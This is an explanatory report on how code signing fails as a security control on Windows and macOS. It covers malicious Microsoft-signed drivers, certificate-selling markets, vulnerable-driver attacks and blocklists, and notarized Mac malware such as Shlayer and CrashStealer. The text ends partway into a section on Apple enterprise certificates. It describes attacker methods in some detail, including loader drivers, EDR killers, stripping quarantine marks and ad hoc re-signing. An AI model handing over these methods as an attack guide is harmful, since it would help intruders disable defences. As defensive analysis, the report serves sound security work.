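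A scan also cannot find code that isn't in the file. The rootkit Trend Micro described was a signed driver that mainly fetched other drivers and ran them in the kernel. Nobody had submitted those drivers to Microsoft, and Windows did not check their signatures because the first driver loaded them itself. Once Windows accepts a loader like this, the loader can run any amount of unsigned code. Group-IB found that about 32% of the malicious drivers it studied were loaders of this kind.

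Laboratory tests probably would not have helped much either, because the developer runs them and malware can run without crashing. Group-IB counts "a crash-free driver" among the few things a submitter really needs.

SentinelOne writes that most security products also implicitly trust anything signed only by Microsoft, especially kernel drivers. Researchers at Trend Micro, and at G DATA two years earlier, each thought at first that the malicious driver they had found was a false alarm because Microsoft had signed it.

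### Signing services, front companies and stolen identities

Investigators agree that the attackers had access to developer accounts, but they have offered several explanations of how they got it. SentinelOne suspected that a supplier got drivers signed and sold them to different groups. It was confident that separate groups had used the drivers it examined, but the drivers worked in much the same way, as if one person had developed them. Microsoft said that a third party had built the Netfilter drivers, which also suggests that different people wrote and submitted them.

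SentinelOne also considered whether several groups had broken into honest developers' systems and used their certificates and accounts. It thought this less likely because the private key for an EV certificate has to be kept on a physical device. The device makes the key hard to copy, but it does not prevent a company's own staff from misusing the key, or a fraudster from obtaining a certificate and selling it with the device.

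People were already selling certificates in this way in 2017. Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, searched 28 forums and dozens of other sites and found four leading sellers of code signing certificates. An ordinary certificate usually cost between $350 and $500. EV certificates cost between $1,600 and $3,000 and came on USB devices that the sellers mailed to buyers. One seller opened an online shop, and the researchers recorded its stock every five minutes for 104 days. In that time, the shop sold 41 ordinary certificates for $16,150. All four sellers claimed that their certificates came directly from CAs and were not stolen.

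To test whether malware authors used such certificates, the researchers collected 14,221 malware samples with valid signatures, containing 1,163 certificates. Among the certificates whose first use they could date, about 45% had signed malware within a month of being issued. Stolen certificates would more often be older, because thieves have to take whatever their victims have. Studies of malware from 2003 to 2014 had found that most of the certificates were stolen, so the researchers concluded that the trade had shifted to certificates obtained for abuse. They could link only five certificates to the shop, and only by inference. Their samples were also Windows malware in general, not drivers specifically, so the study shows that a market existed but not that it supplied the attackers of 2021 to 2023.

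Group-IB's evidence relates more directly to those attacks. It identified at least ten sellers of EV certificates in 2025 and thinks most of the certificates come from fraudulent company registrations or the stolen identities of real companies. It cites one group that registered fake companies in the United States and Britain and sold the resulting certificates for $260 to $15,000 each. It also investigated several companies whose certificates had been used to sign malicious drivers. One had no working website or other public presence and had begun signing malicious drivers within two months of its creation.

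These explanations are compatible, since a signing service needs identities and could use front companies, stolen identities or both. The case for shared suppliers is fairly strong. Group-IB found the same certificates and WHCP accounts behind apparently unrelated malware, and reports that the Cuba, Hive and LockBit ransomware groups all used POORTRY. The product on sale may also have changed. Kozák and colleagues found certificates for sale but no one offering to sign files for a fee, whereas Group-IB found several sellers offering drivers already signed by Microsoft, which buyers can use without a certificate or account of their own.

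It is much less clear how often the companies named in the signatures were fronts rather than victims. Group-IB found that most of the names were Chinese, but it judged this from company names and Chinese characters in the files. These indicate whose identity the submitter used, not where the submitter was. Group-IB also cautions that its hypotheses about how attackers abused the process are unverified.

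### What Group-IB counted

Group-IB's dataset, the broadest covering several years, links more than 620 malicious signed drivers from 2020 to the first quarter of 2025 to over 80 certificates and over 60 accounts in Microsoft's own signing programme, WHCP. Group-IB found that since 2020 attackers had come to use WHCP more often than cross-signing certificates. The numbers peaked in 2022, when researchers identified more than 250 drivers and about 34 certificates and accounts.

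Group-IB's dataset contains only drivers that somebody has discovered and recognised as malicious. Its total for both signing routes is far smaller than the thousands of drivers with forged signing dates that Talos reported, so it must omit much of the cross-signed malware. The dataset therefore cannot establish how large the shift towards WHCP was. A shift is plausible, because Windows had closed cross-signing to legitimate new drivers and attackers would have noticed that WHCP signatures were better trusted.

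Counting drivers can also mislead, because dozens of variants of one driver may each count separately and raise the total without any new attacker or technique. The numbers of certificates and accounts are a better guide to how often somebody got past the identity checks. Group-IB could not establish a link to any known group for more than 390 of the signed variants, so the number of groups involved is uncertain. It also does not report how many drivers Microsoft signed or rejected in these years, so the figures do not give a failure rate.

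Group-IB sells protection against such threats, so its statement that abuse is "growing" deserves some care, especially since the same publication reports a decline after 2022. This is no reason to reject its figures, and individual discoveries by G DATA, Bitdefender, Sophos and others support the general picture.

### Did Microsoft's later checks reduce the abuse?

Microsoft promised to improve its process after each disclosure. In 2021 it was refining access, validation and signing. In December 2022 it was working on "long-term solutions to address these deceptive practices and prevent future customer impacts", and it used the same words in July 2023. Ars Technica's *Microsoft signing keys keep getting hijacked* (2023) remarked on how closely the July statement copied the December one. (The headline is inaccurate, since the attackers abused the signing process and did not take Microsoft's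 keys.)

Any changes Microsoft made after Netfilter did not stop the attackers of 2022. The certificate it used to sign the Cuba-linked drivers became valid on 7 June 2022, so Microsoft must have signed them at least eleven months after its first promise. The evidence that its December 2022 promise also failed is weaker. Many of the drivers Microsoft revoked in July 2023 were older than that promise, and Trend Micro does not date the signatures on the rootkit it reported that June. Those disclosures may largely have exposed failures from before the promise.

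One attack in early 2023 suggests that detection, at least, had some effect. Trend Micro found that the attackers first tried a Microsoft-signed POORTRY driver that Mandiant had already exposed. Security products now recognised it, and the attackers switched to an updated driver with a signature that Windows accepted, made with a stolen or leaked certificate.

Group-IB credits the decline in its count after 2022 to the security industry, which had begun to report abused certificates and accounts more often. Better checks by Microsoft could also explain it. Part of the decline may come from delayed discovery: FiveSys circulated for about a year before Bitdefender described it, so a count that ends in early 2025 will miss some drivers signed in 2023 and 2024. Group-IB still found sellers offering Microsoft-signed drivers that disable security software.

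The changes Microsoft has announced do not resolve the problem. Keeping attestation-signed drivers out of Windows Update does not hinder attackers who install their drivers themselves, as the attackers in these cases did. Microsoft has published no figures on how many malicious submissions its stricter 2025 package checks catch. In 2026, Microsoft began to block cross-signed drivers. Closing that older route may even make a fraudulently obtained Microsoft signature more valuable.

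Barry Vengerik of Mandiant doubted that Microsoft could do much beyond detecting more of the malicious files that people submit. He told eSecurity Planet (*Malware in Signed Microsoft Drivers*) that he expected the problem to continue, and advised organisations to watch how drivers behave instead of trusting the signature.

Some prominent recent attacks used drivers that legitimate companies had written and shipped, so the attackers did not need to submit anything fraudulent to Microsoft. Vectra AI's *A Valid Microsoft Signature Does Not Mean a Driver Is Safe* describes two examples, a campaign from December 2025 and a set of attack tools exposed in June 2026. Better checks on developers' identities would not have prevented these attacks, because the developers were real and had no part in them. These examples do not show that criminals have stopped sending malware to Microsoft for signing.

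## Legitimate signed drivers with exploitable flaws

Honest companies have shipped many signed drivers with security flaws. An attacker can copy one of these drivers to a victim's PC and exploit it to reach the Windows kernel, without having to write a driver. Security researchers call this "bring your own vulnerable driver" (BYOVD). It works even if the victim has never owned the product the driver belongs to.

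### How a flawed driver gives kernel access

A program that controls a PC's fans can't adjust them directly, so it sends a request to its driver, which adjusts them from inside the kernel. A well-written driver checks where a request comes from and limits what it will do. Without these safeguards, any program that can send requests to the driver can use its kernel privileges.

The games company Capcom shipped an anti-cheat driver with an extreme flaw. On request, the driver turned off a processor protection and ran whatever code the requesting program supplied, with full kernel privileges.

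Signature enforcement doesn't stop such an attack, because the signature is valid and the file is exactly what the vendor shipped. Fixing the flaw in a new version doesn't help much either, because the attacker can bring the old version, which still has a valid signature.

An attacker who can load a driver already has administrator rights, but since version 8.1 Windows has been able to protect certain processes, including those of security software, so that only kernel code can end them. An attacker who gains kernel access through a single flawed driver can also turn off the signature check and then load unsigned drivers.

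### What the NDSS study found

*Unveiling BYOVD Threats*, a study by Monzani, Parata and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, searched for drivers that attackers can abuse in this way. It began with two sets of signed 64-bit drivers. The first contained 917 that Microsoft or the volunteer project LOLDrivers had listed as vulnerable. The other contained 5,589 that had no reported flaws but used at least one kernel function that attackers often abuse.

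The researchers then searched VirusTotal for programs that had written any of these drivers to disk. They kept programs flagged by fewer than 6 antivirus engines or by more than 49, and removed near-duplicates. This left 8,779 programs and 773 drivers.

Each program ran for two minutes on a virtual Windows 10 PC. The monitoring software ran outside the virtual PC, where malware could not easily interfere with it. The researchers also started dummy processes named after antivirus products, to give the malware something to attack.

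| | Known vulnerable drivers | Drivers with no reported flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Programs run | 2,995 | 5,784 |
| Programs that loaded a driver | 1,471 | 1,412 |
| Programs that triggered suspicious behaviour | 304 | 442 |
| Drivers, counted by name | 162 | 611 |
| Drivers that loaded | 106 | 118 |
| Drivers that behaved suspiciously | 44 | 48 |

The 48 suspicious drivers with no reported flaws were potential discoveries. After checking by hand, the researchers reported seven files, covering six driver names, to Microsoft, the vendors and LOLDrivers. Neither Microsoft nor the vendors had replied by July 2025.

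The paper's abstract overstates both numbers when it describes "8,779 malware samples that load 773 distinct signed drivers". The paper itself classes 5,530 of the programs, which few antivirus engines flagged, as potentially benign. Only 224 of the drivers loaded during the tests. "Previously unknown" also needs qualification, because the security company Check Point had already described attacks using TrueSight, one of the six names. The new finding was a particular file that neither list contained.

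Not all of the 48 drivers are vulnerable. In 391 of the 442 cases, the suspicious behaviour was a change to memory permissions that may only reflect poor programming. The method also misses many vulnerable drivers. Of the 106 known vulnerable drivers that loaded, 62 showed no suspicious behaviour. Many of these let a program write anywhere in kernel memory. The researchers did not try to monitor such writes because doing so would have slowed the system too much.

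We therefore can't infer from the study what share of signed drivers is vulnerable, or how often attackers use the vulnerable ones. It does show that both lists were incomplete, and that programs already in circulation were abusing drivers missing from both. The results are weaker evidence about current PCs, because the researchers did not test with Windows 11 or with its virtualization-based protections turned on.

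### Tools that disable security software

Ransomware groups use vulnerable drivers to turn off security software shortly before they encrypt a victim's files. The Slovak security company ESET calls tools that do this "EDR killers". EDR stands for endpoint detection and response, a type of software that monitors PCs for intrusions.

ESET's *EDR killers explained*, published in March 2026, counts almost 90 of these tools in active use. Fifty-four of them bring a vulnerable driver, and together they abuse 35 different drivers. MS-ISAC's *Prominent Qilin Ransomware Leveraging Tool to Disable Endpoint Security Products* (2026), a briefing from an American information-sharing centre, repeats these figures. ESET counts the tools it detects rather than attacks, so the figures don't show how often attackers use each tool or driver.

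Another 15 are anti-rootkit programs or other freely available software. Anti-rootkit programs have their own drivers because they need kernel access to find and remove hidden malware. Many let the user shut down protected processes with a few clicks, and attackers use that feature to shut down antivirus software. These drivers have no flaw in the usual sense, because they work as their developers intended.

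One of the drivers Monzani and colleagues reported, probmon.sys, also appears in ESET's list of files connected with EDR killers. The two published hashes are identical, so this is the same file.

ESET writes that thousands of legitimate drivers are vulnerable but that ransomware groups use relatively few of them. Blocking those few would disrupt current tools, but the tools' developers can switch to other drivers. The developer of one commercial tool swapped its driver for another and changed little else. The ransomware group Warlock has abused at least nine drivers, and in recent attacks it has sometimes tried dozens of tools against a single victim.

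### The vulnerable driver blocklist

Microsoft's main response is the vulnerable driver blocklist, a list of drivers that Windows should refuse despite their valid signatures. Microsoft adds drivers with known flaws that could give an attacker kernel privileges, malicious drivers, and certificates used to sign malware. It also adds non-malicious drivers that bypass Windows' security model in a way an attacker could exploit. Anyone can submit a driver for analysis.

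Microsoft's blocklist is meant for drivers that other companies developed, which may explain one gap that Monzani and colleagues found. The list did not include termdd.sys, an old Microsoft driver with a flaw known since 2010, which four of their programs abused.

An entry can identify a driver by its hash, file name, version number or signing certificate, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft takes action to eliminate potential Windows 11 vulnerability*. The choice matters because attackers can make many variants of one file. According to ESET, Check Point found that attackers had created more than 2,500 validly signed variants of the TrueSight driver. Microsoft would need a separate entry for each variant if it used the hash of the whole file. An entry based on the version number, or on the hash of only the part that the signature covers, could block many at once.

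Microsoft introduced the blocklist as an optional feature in Windows 10 version 1809. It applied to PCs that ran in the restricted S mode or had memory integrity turned on, which uses virtualization to protect the kernel's code checks. Since Windows 11 version 22H2, released in 2022, the blocklist has been enabled by default on all devices, but users can turn it off in the Windows Security app.

### Updates that did not arrive

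In December 2021, Microsoft wrote that it regularly updated the blocklist and sent it out through Windows Update. The following year Will Dormann, an analyst at the security company Analygence, found that Windows 10 wasn't receiving these updates. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft addresses outdated driver blocklist issue in October 2022 preview updates* (2022) reports that the list on fully updated PCs dated from 12 December 2019, so people who had turned on the protection were relying on a list almost three years old.

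Microsoft acknowledged "a gap in synchronization across OS versions" and explained that it had been updating its vulnerable driver blocklist only in full Windows releases. Its October 2022 preview update gave older versions the same list as Windows 11 22H2. According to The Stack's *Windows fails to update vulnerable driver blocklist for three years*, Microsoft also revised its guidance to say that the list changed with each major release of Windows, with occasional updates in between.

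As of December 2025, Microsoft's documentation still said that the driver blocklist was usually updated with major Windows releases, once or twice a year, though the latest list was also available as an optional update. A 2026 report by the security company Guardsix cites a newer Microsoft statement that the company updates the list quarterly and also delivers updates through monthly Windows servicing. Even on that schedule, attackers can have weeks or months to use a newly discovered vulnerable driver.

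The list on a PC is also shorter than the one Microsoft publishes for administrators to download. In September 2025, CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, added an entry for this difference. According to the entry, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2022-50238* (2025), some drivers had stayed off the PC list for longer than the expected monthly update cycle. Microsoft replied that the shorter list is deliberate because the full one may cause problems for general users. The NVD's *CVE-2022-50238 Detail* marks the entry as disputed.

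The blocklist's coverage is hard to measure. Monzani and colleagues counted 420 driver hashes in Microsoft's list and 1,805 drivers in LOLDrivers, but these counts don't show what share of known vulnerable drivers Microsoft blocks, because entries based on a certificate or version number can cover many files and the two lists use different criteria. Microsoft says only that it does not guarantee to block every vulnerable driver.

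### Why blocking a driver breaks working hardware

Most PCs with a vulnerable driver have it because their owners use the product it supports. If Windows blocks the driver, the product may stop working, and in rare cases Windows crashes. Microsoft therefore delays some blocks while vendors get their customers to install a fixed version.

Suppose a million PCs use a disk controller whose driver has a flaw. The manufacturer releases a fixed driver, and 900,000 owners install it within three months. If Microsoft blocks the old driver on the day of the fix, it could disable up to a million controllers. If it waits three months, it disables 100,000, but in the meantime attackers can use the old driver against any PC that will load it. Most of those PCs have never had the controller, so their owners would lose nothing from an immediate block.

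An optional Windows rule partly separates these two groups. It stops programs from writing a known vulnerable driver to disk but doesn't block one already there. The controller's owner can keep using the driver, while an attacker who brings it to another PC should fail to install it. The rule doesn't help if the attacker finds a vulnerable driver already on the machine.

Revoking the vendor's certificate could do much more damage. In *How Microsoft blocks vulnerable and malicious drivers in Defender, third-party security tools*, Microsoft's Weston discussed the case of a certificate leaked from a very large vendor: "If we revoke that, everyone's devices may stop working." He called the blocklist a faster, more precise alternative. Before adding a driver, Microsoft considers how many devices would stop working and whether the vendor has a fix.

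Revoking a driver's certificate may also fail to stop the attack. ESET cites an intrusion, analysed by the security company Huntress in February 2026, in which attackers abused a driver whose certificate had expired and been revoked.

There are few public figures on how much hardware and software the blocklist has broken. Readers' comments on gHacks' *Windows Defender* mention a Western Digital backup drive and a network tool that were incompatible with the protection, and two legitimate programs whose drivers it blocks. These are anecdotes, but they illustrate why a user might turn the blocklist off, losing protection against every other driver on the list.

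### Allow lists and blocklists

A blocklist permits every signed driver that nobody has listed, whereas an allow list permits only the drivers it names. Microsoft recommends allow lists "wherever possible" and presents the blocklist as a fallback when an allow list isn't feasible.

A company with 2,000 identical laptops might need 80 drivers for their hardware and software. If it uses an allow list of those 80, an attacker can't bring in a vulnerable driver from an unrelated product and must find a flaw in one that the company uses. With a blocklist, the attacker can use any flawed driver that Microsoft hasn't listed yet. The company may still have to remove one of its 80 drivers if someone discovers a flaw in it, but it can find out in advance which laptops depend on that driver.

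The allow list gives this protection only if it names individual drivers, not just trusted signers. The Windows Driver Policy of April 2026 falls short because it trusts WHCP signatures in general and uses its allow list only for cross-signed drivers.

The main drawback is maintenance. Red Canary, a security company, writes that a robust allow list takes significant work to deploy at scale. Administrators must inventory the drivers, test the list and revise it whenever their organization buys new equipment or a vendor releases an update. A configuration mistake could block every driver. *Detect and Block Execution of Vulnerable Drivers*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends first testing a blocking policy in audit mode, where Windows records what the policy would block but still lets it run.

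This work is reasonable for a hospital or bank with standard PCs and staff to manage them. Home users have more varied hardware and nobody to maintain a list of allowed drivers. Microsoft could maintain one for them, but the list would have to include drivers for almost every product still in use, and some would inevitably have undiscovered flaws. A frequently updated blocklist is more realistic for home users.

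Both kinds of list take effect late in an attack. ESET notes that by the time intruders try to load a driver, they usually have high privileges already and are close to encrypting the victim's files. If one driver fails, they can try another, or use one of the growing number of tools that interfere with security software without loading a driver.

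## Gatekeeper and notarization on the Mac

Windows enforces signatures on drivers, but a Mac also checks the ordinary apps that people download. By default, Gatekeeper refuses to open an app from outside the App Store unless the developer has signed it with a certificate from Apple and Apple has notarized it, or scanned it for malware. (Apple also uses the word "notarization" for a different check on iOS apps in the EU.)

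Apple leaves the developer's signature in place and issues a separate "ticket" for each item it has scanned. Apple can therefore revoke one ticket, or one developer's certificate, without affecting anyone else's software, unlike Microsoft with its shared driver certificate.

### From the developer to the first launch

Suppose a developer has written an app that sorts photos and wants to offer it on her own website. It reaches a user in these steps:

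1. She joins Apple's developer programme for $99 a year, which entitles her to a Developer ID certificate. macOS accepts developer certificates only from Apple, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *What’s happening with code signing and future macOS?* (2026), an article on a website about how Macs work.
2. She signs the app with this certificate and includes a secure timestamp. She must also turn on the "hardened runtime", a set of restrictions on what the app can do while it runs. If the app needs an exception, she has to declare it.
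3. She uploads the app to Apple's notary service, which scans it automatically. This usually takes less than an hour, according to Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution*.
4. If the scan finds no problem, Apple issues a ticket and publishes it online. She attaches a copy to the app, which Apple calls stapling, so that Gatekeeper can find the ticket even when the Mac is offline.
5. A user downloads the app, and the browser adds a quarantine mark to the file.
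6. When the user first opens the app, the mark triggers Gatekeeper, which checks the signature and the ticket. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, adds that Gatekeeper contacts Apple's servers to make sure Apple has not revoked the ticket.
7. XProtect, the antivirus software built into macOS, compares the app with descriptions of known malware. If it finds no match and the user agrees to open the app, the app runs.

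Apple can still block the app later. Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS* explains that XProtect checks the app again whenever it changes or Apple updates the malware descriptions. A Mac looks for those updates once a day by default, and it checks for revoked tickets much more often.

Suppose someone steals the developer's key and distributes a malicious version 4 of her app. Apple keeps a record of the software it has notarized under each key, so it can revoke the ticket for version 4 while versions 1 to 3 keep working. It can also block malicious apps it never notarized. But this kind of revocation identifies particular files, so it misses a slightly altered copy. XProtect's descriptions are more general and can match variants that Apple has not seen.

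Gatekeeper depends heavily on the quarantine mark. *Apps downloaded via curl bypass Gatekeeper* (2025), a thread on Apple's user forum, describes a Mac set to allow only App Store apps. The Mac blocked an app downloaded with Safari but opened the same app without a warning when the owner downloaded it with curl, a command-line tool that does not add the mark. XProtect should still check such an app for malware, because Apple applies that check to all software at first launch, however it reached the Mac.

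### What Apple discloses about the scan

Apple says its notary service is an automated system that checks for malicious content and code-signing problems, and that notarization "is not App Review". People review App Store apps, which must also run in a sandbox that restricts their access to other apps' data. Notarization appears to involve no human in most cases. Thomas Reed, who had notarized software many times, writes in Malwarebytes' *Apple's notarization process fails to protect* (2020) that approval usually took no more than a couple of minutes.

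According to Apple's *Q&A with the Mac notary service team* (2024), the team builds a profile of each developer's software, partly to keep new malware descriptions from blocking legitimate apps. It selects some uploads for further analysis, which takes longer. It may reject an app that could damage a computer even if the app is not malicious, and it may suspend a developer's account if its activity changes drastically.

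Apple's rules for developers cover much more than malware. *Protecting Users from Suspicious Software* prohibits apps that install undisclosed components, change network settings without consent or direct users to lower their security. Apple does not say which of these violations the scan can detect, or how it recognises malware. Reed thinks the secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could use the details to avoid detection. Because of this secrecy, outsiders learn about the scan mainly from the malware it has missed.

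### How Apple tightened the rules

When Apple introduced Gatekeeper in 2012, an app needed only a Developer ID signature to pass. Nobody had to inspect the software, so malware authors could buy a certificate for $99 and sign their programs. Apple could revoke the certificate once someone found the malware, but Reed cites one Mac program, FruitFly, that went undetected for at least ten years.

Apple added notarization in 2018 with macOS Mojave. It was optional at first, and MacRumors (2018) reported that developers who used it would get a "more streamlined Gatekeeper dialog". Apple then made it compulsory in stages. From macOS 10.14.5, Apple required notarization for software signed with new Developer ID certificates and for new or updated kernel extensions, the Mac's equivalent of kernel drivers. From macOS Catalina (10.15), the requirement covered all Developer ID software built after 1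 June 2019.

Many existing apps did not meet the technical requirements for notarization. In September 2019, Apple temporarily allowed developers to notarize apps that lacked the hardened runtime, a secure timestamp or signatures on some components (*Notarizing Your Mac Software for macOS Catalina*, 2019). Apple ended this concession on 3 February 2020 (*Update to Notarization Prerequisites*, 2019). Apps already notarized under the looser requirements continued to run.

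Users could still override a refusal by Control-clicking an app and choosing to open it. Apple removed this shortcut in macOS Sequoia, as MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Makes It Harder to Override Gatekeeper Security* (2024) reports. Users now have to approve the app in the Privacy & Security section of System Settings. Pixel Envy's *MacOS Sequoia Raises the Gatekeeper Walls*, a technology blog post, objects that the change mostly inconveniences developers and other technically skilled people. An organisation that manages its staff's Macs can prevent staff from overriding Gatekeeper.

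Apple's changes in 2026 have mainly addressed ways around Gatekeeper. After talking to Apple's security team, Snell reports in *Apple escalates macOS defenses while honoring its open nature* that scammers began asking victims to paste commands into Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, after Apple made Gatekeeper harder to override. Since version 26.4, macOS has blocked certain pasted commands with a warning. It is more lenient if it finds developer tools on the Mac, which suggest that the user is experienced.

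In January 2026 the Eclectic Light Company wrote that Apple had not warned of any changes to developer certificates or notarization in macOS 27 or later, and that changes seemed unlikely in the near future.

Snell recalls that in 2018 a member of Apple's security team promised that Apple would never stop Mac users from running any code they wanted. Apple has kept that promise, but since November 2020, Macs with Apple's own processors have required a signature on all executable code. An "ad hoc" signature is enough. It uses no certificate and doesn't identify the signer, and anyone can create one on their own Mac. People can therefore still run programs they have written themselves, but malware can be signed the same way.

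### Shlayer gets notarized

On 28 August 2020, Peter Dantini noticed that homebrew.sh, which imitated the address of a popular developer tool, was sending visitors to a fake Adobe Flash Player update. Such campaigns were common, but macOS usually blocked their installers because Apple had not notarized them. This time, macOS accepted the installers. Dantini told Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle, who used a macOS command to confirm that they were notarized. On his website, Objective-See, Wardle describes them as the first malicious code he knew of that Apple had notarized.

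The installers contained Shlayer, which Kaspersky had called the most prevalent Mac malware. Shlayer installs adware. Wardle ran the installers in a virtual machine and found that they extracted an encrypted program from an image file, decrypted it, ran it and deleted it.

Apple revoked the certificates the same day. It also disabled the developer account and thanked the researchers, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Notarization Process Repeatedly Approved Malware for Mac*. But on 30 August the website was still offering notarized installers, now signed under another developer's name. Wardle found that someone had signed the new version on the afternoon of 28 August, probably after Apple's first response. It was nearly identical to the revoked version.

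Reed compared a notarized copy of Shlayer with an older one and found only minor differences in the parts he examined. He concluded that the scan either could not detect Shlayer at all or was easy for its developers to evade. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* gives a more sympathetic explanation. Shlayer changed often, and security experts had long considered matching known patterns unsuitable for detecting it, so a quick automated scan was likely to miss it.

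Within about a week, according to the same article, Wardle reported that Shlayer's authors had stopped notarizing it and gone back to tricking users into overriding Gatekeeper. This is some evidence that they found notarization more trouble than it was worth.

### Notarized apps that download malware later

Shlayer's installers contained the malicious code. More recent attackers have had Apple notarize an app that contains little objectionable code and downloads the malware after it starts.

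In December 2025, *From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, 2025) described a new version of MacSync, a program that steals information from Macs. Xhaflaire works for Jamf, which sells security software for Apple devices. The attackers distributed a notarized installer for a supposed messaging app. When a victim opened it, the installer quit if there was no internet connection. Otherwise, it fetched a script from the attackers' server, removed the script's quarantine mark and ran it. Jamf reported the developer's identity to Apple, which then revoked the certificate.

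The attackers had padded the download with unrelated PDF files. Some copies on VirusTotal triggered only one antivirus engine, so Apple was not alone in missing them. Jamf had also seen similar methods in recent versions of Odyssey, another program that steals information.

A case from July 2026 took more steps. Xhaflaire (2026), in *CrashStealer*, describes malware that collects data from 14 password managers and about 80 browser extensions for cryptocurrency wallets. It reached victims through a notarized app called Werkbit:

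1. Werkbit fetched a command from a file on GitHub, a site where developers share code.
2. The command downloaded a script from the attackers' server.
3. The script downloaded CrashStealer and removed the marks that macOS attaches to downloaded files.
4. The script replaced CrashStealer's signature with an ad hoc one and started the program.

The app the attackers submitted to Apple's notary service did not contain CrashStealer, so the service had no copy of it to scan. Microsoft's scan had the same problem with signed drivers that loaded other drivers. Apple could run each submitted app to see what it downloads, but an attacker can have the server send something harmless until the scan is over. The Werkbit website also required a meeting PIN to download the installer, which kept casual visitors, and presumably some researchers, from getting a copy.

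CrashStealer also makes a second copy of itself and signs it again with an ad hoc signature, which changes the file's hash although the program is the same. If Apple revokes the first file by its hash, the revocation will miss the copy.

There are few figures on how common such cases are. Moonlock, the security division of the software company MacPaw, found that 22% of the malicious Mac programs in its data had valid or recently revoked Apple developer certificates, according to MacTech's *MacPaw releases ‘Mid-2026 macOS Threat Report’* (2026). The share that Apple had notarized may differ, because a developer can sign a program without submitting it for notarization. In April 2026 The Eclectic Light Company wrote that fraudulent apps are commonly notarized and that some have even come from the App Store, so human review does not catch them all either.

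### When the check itself fails

*All Your Macs Are Belong To Us* (Wardle, 2021) describes a macOS flaw, CVE-2021-30657, that let an app bypass the quarantine warning, Gatekeeper and the notarization requirement. Because of a logic error, macOS did not recognise certain script-based apps as apps, so it skipped the checks and malware could run without having passed the notarization scan.

The Shlayer malware was exploiting the flaw before Apple fixed it. Eight months earlier, its developers had gotten installers past Apple's notarization scan. With the flaw, they no longer needed Apple's approval. A better scan would not have stopped them, because their malware could run without a notarization ticket or even a signature. Apple fixed the flaw in a macOS update, which protected only the Macs that installed it.

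Mysk's *Silent Replacement of Trusted macOS App Executables* (2026) reports a different weakness, which affects apps the user already trusts. An attacker who can run code on a Mac, even without administrator rights, can replace the main program inside an app the user downloaded from the web. The next time the user opens the app, the attacker's code runs without a warning. Mysk found the problem in macOS 26 and in test versions of macOS 27, but Apple decided it did not need a security fix. XProtect is supposed to check an app again after it changes, but it recognises only malware that resembles something Apple has already described.

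### The outage of November 2020

Macs also check whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate by querying an Apple server using the standard Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). In November 2020 that server had problems, and apps on many Macs would not open, although nothing was wrong with the apps or their signatures.

Stapled tickets did not prevent this. They let Gatekeeper confirm offline that Apple has notarized an app, but the certificate query is separate. The Verge (2020) confused the two checks in its first report and published a correction.

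Any system that checks for revocation online needs a rule for when the server doesn't respond. If a Mac opens an app anyway, an attacker who can block the connection can keep using a revoked certificate. If it waits or refuses, a fault at Apple can stop people from using software they already have.

The outage also drew attention to what the queries reveal. Each query identifies a developer's certificate, not the app, but many developers publish only one or two apps. Critics complained that Apple could work out which programs people used and when. The queries were also unencrypted, so others on the network could read them.

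Apple replied that it did not use the data to learn what individual users were running. It promised to introduce an encrypted protocol, better protection against server failures and an opt-out for users within a year. As of late July 2021, The Eclectic Light Company was not aware that Apple had delivered any of the three (*A Short History of Malware Protection in macOS*, 2021).

### Does notarization work?

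After the Shlayer case, Reed wrote that notarization was starting to look like "less security and more security theater". Wardle worried that it could put people at more risk, because they might trust any app Apple had approved. Developers have also complained. *Notarized Mac App That Downloads Malware* (2025) quotes one who calls many of Apple's protections "merely punishments for Mac users and honest Mac developers". The scan delays most honest developers only briefly, but it can hold up an urgent fix. In February 2026, one developer reported that an upload had been waiting for more than 27 hours.

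The Eclectic Light Company makes the best case for notarization. To get malware notarized, its developers need a developer account, a certificate and a build of the program for that account, and they have to start again after Apple revokes these. They also give Apple a copy of every version they submit, along with account details and some data from the Mac that uploaded it. Developers of unsigned malware avoid all of this, and Apple has to find their programs itself.

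These obstacles hinder attackers, but only to a limited extent. Those behind Shlayer had a new account ready within hours, and the name on an account may be false or belong to someone else. Apple responds quickly only after somebody has noticed the malware. Outside researchers reported the Shlayer, MacSync and CrashStealer apps to Apple.

Revocation also helps more against some kinds of malware than others. Adware earns money as long as it stays on a Mac, so blocking it after a week cuts off most of its income. A program like CrashStealer can copy a victim's passwords the first time it runs, so revoking its installer a day later protects only the people who haven't opened it yet.

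Gatekeeper has probably made it harder to trick people into opening malware. In 2020 Reed saw many infections from unsigned apps that came with instructions for overriding Gatekeeper. Snell reports that most scammers have since given up on that method. But according to Moonlock, the most common attack on Macs in the first half of 2026 was ClickFix, in which a web page persuades users to run the malware themselves, typically by pasting a command into Terminal. After Apple closed off the older method, attackers moved to one that may fool fewer people, but nobody has published figures that would show this.

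Apple could settle part of the argument by publishing how many submissions it rejects as malware and how many notarized apps it later revokes, but it publishes neither. If researchers find ten notarized malicious apps in a year, outsiders cannot tell whether Apple stopped 990 of 1,000 malicious submissions, which would be excellent, or 10 of 20, which would be poor.

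## Apple enterprise certificates used to avoid the App Store

A Mac's owner can override Gatekeeper, but an iPhone runs only code signed with a certificate from Apple. For most apps that means going through the App Store, where Apple verifies the developer's identity and reviews the app. Companies that write apps for their own staff can instead use the Apple Developer Enterprise Program. Apple issues each member an enterprise certificate to sign apps and install them on staff devices without App Store review.

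Apple's contract limits apps signed with an enterprise certificate to a company's employees, but the apps also run on other people's iPhones. Facebook, Google, software pirates and spyware makers have all used these certificates to distribute apps to the public.

### Why companies need an exception

An app that shows the canteen menu is no use to outsiders, and a company would not want to publish an app that shows its sales figures. Companies also have their own staff test unfinished versions of their public apps.

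Apple now offers other ways to distribute some apps without listing them publicly on the App Store. According to Apple, ordinary developers can distribute private apps to particular businesses, or give test versions to as many as 10,000 people through its TestFlight service. But the private apps have to pass App Review. A developer's blog post, *Apple's quest to discontinue enterprise accounts* (2023), complains that TestFlight also requires review of initial builds and that apps cannot stay there permanently. Apple reserves the enterprise programme for apps that these alternatives don't suit.

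### How an in-house app gets onto a phone

Suppose a delivery company with 600 employees has written an app for its drivers.

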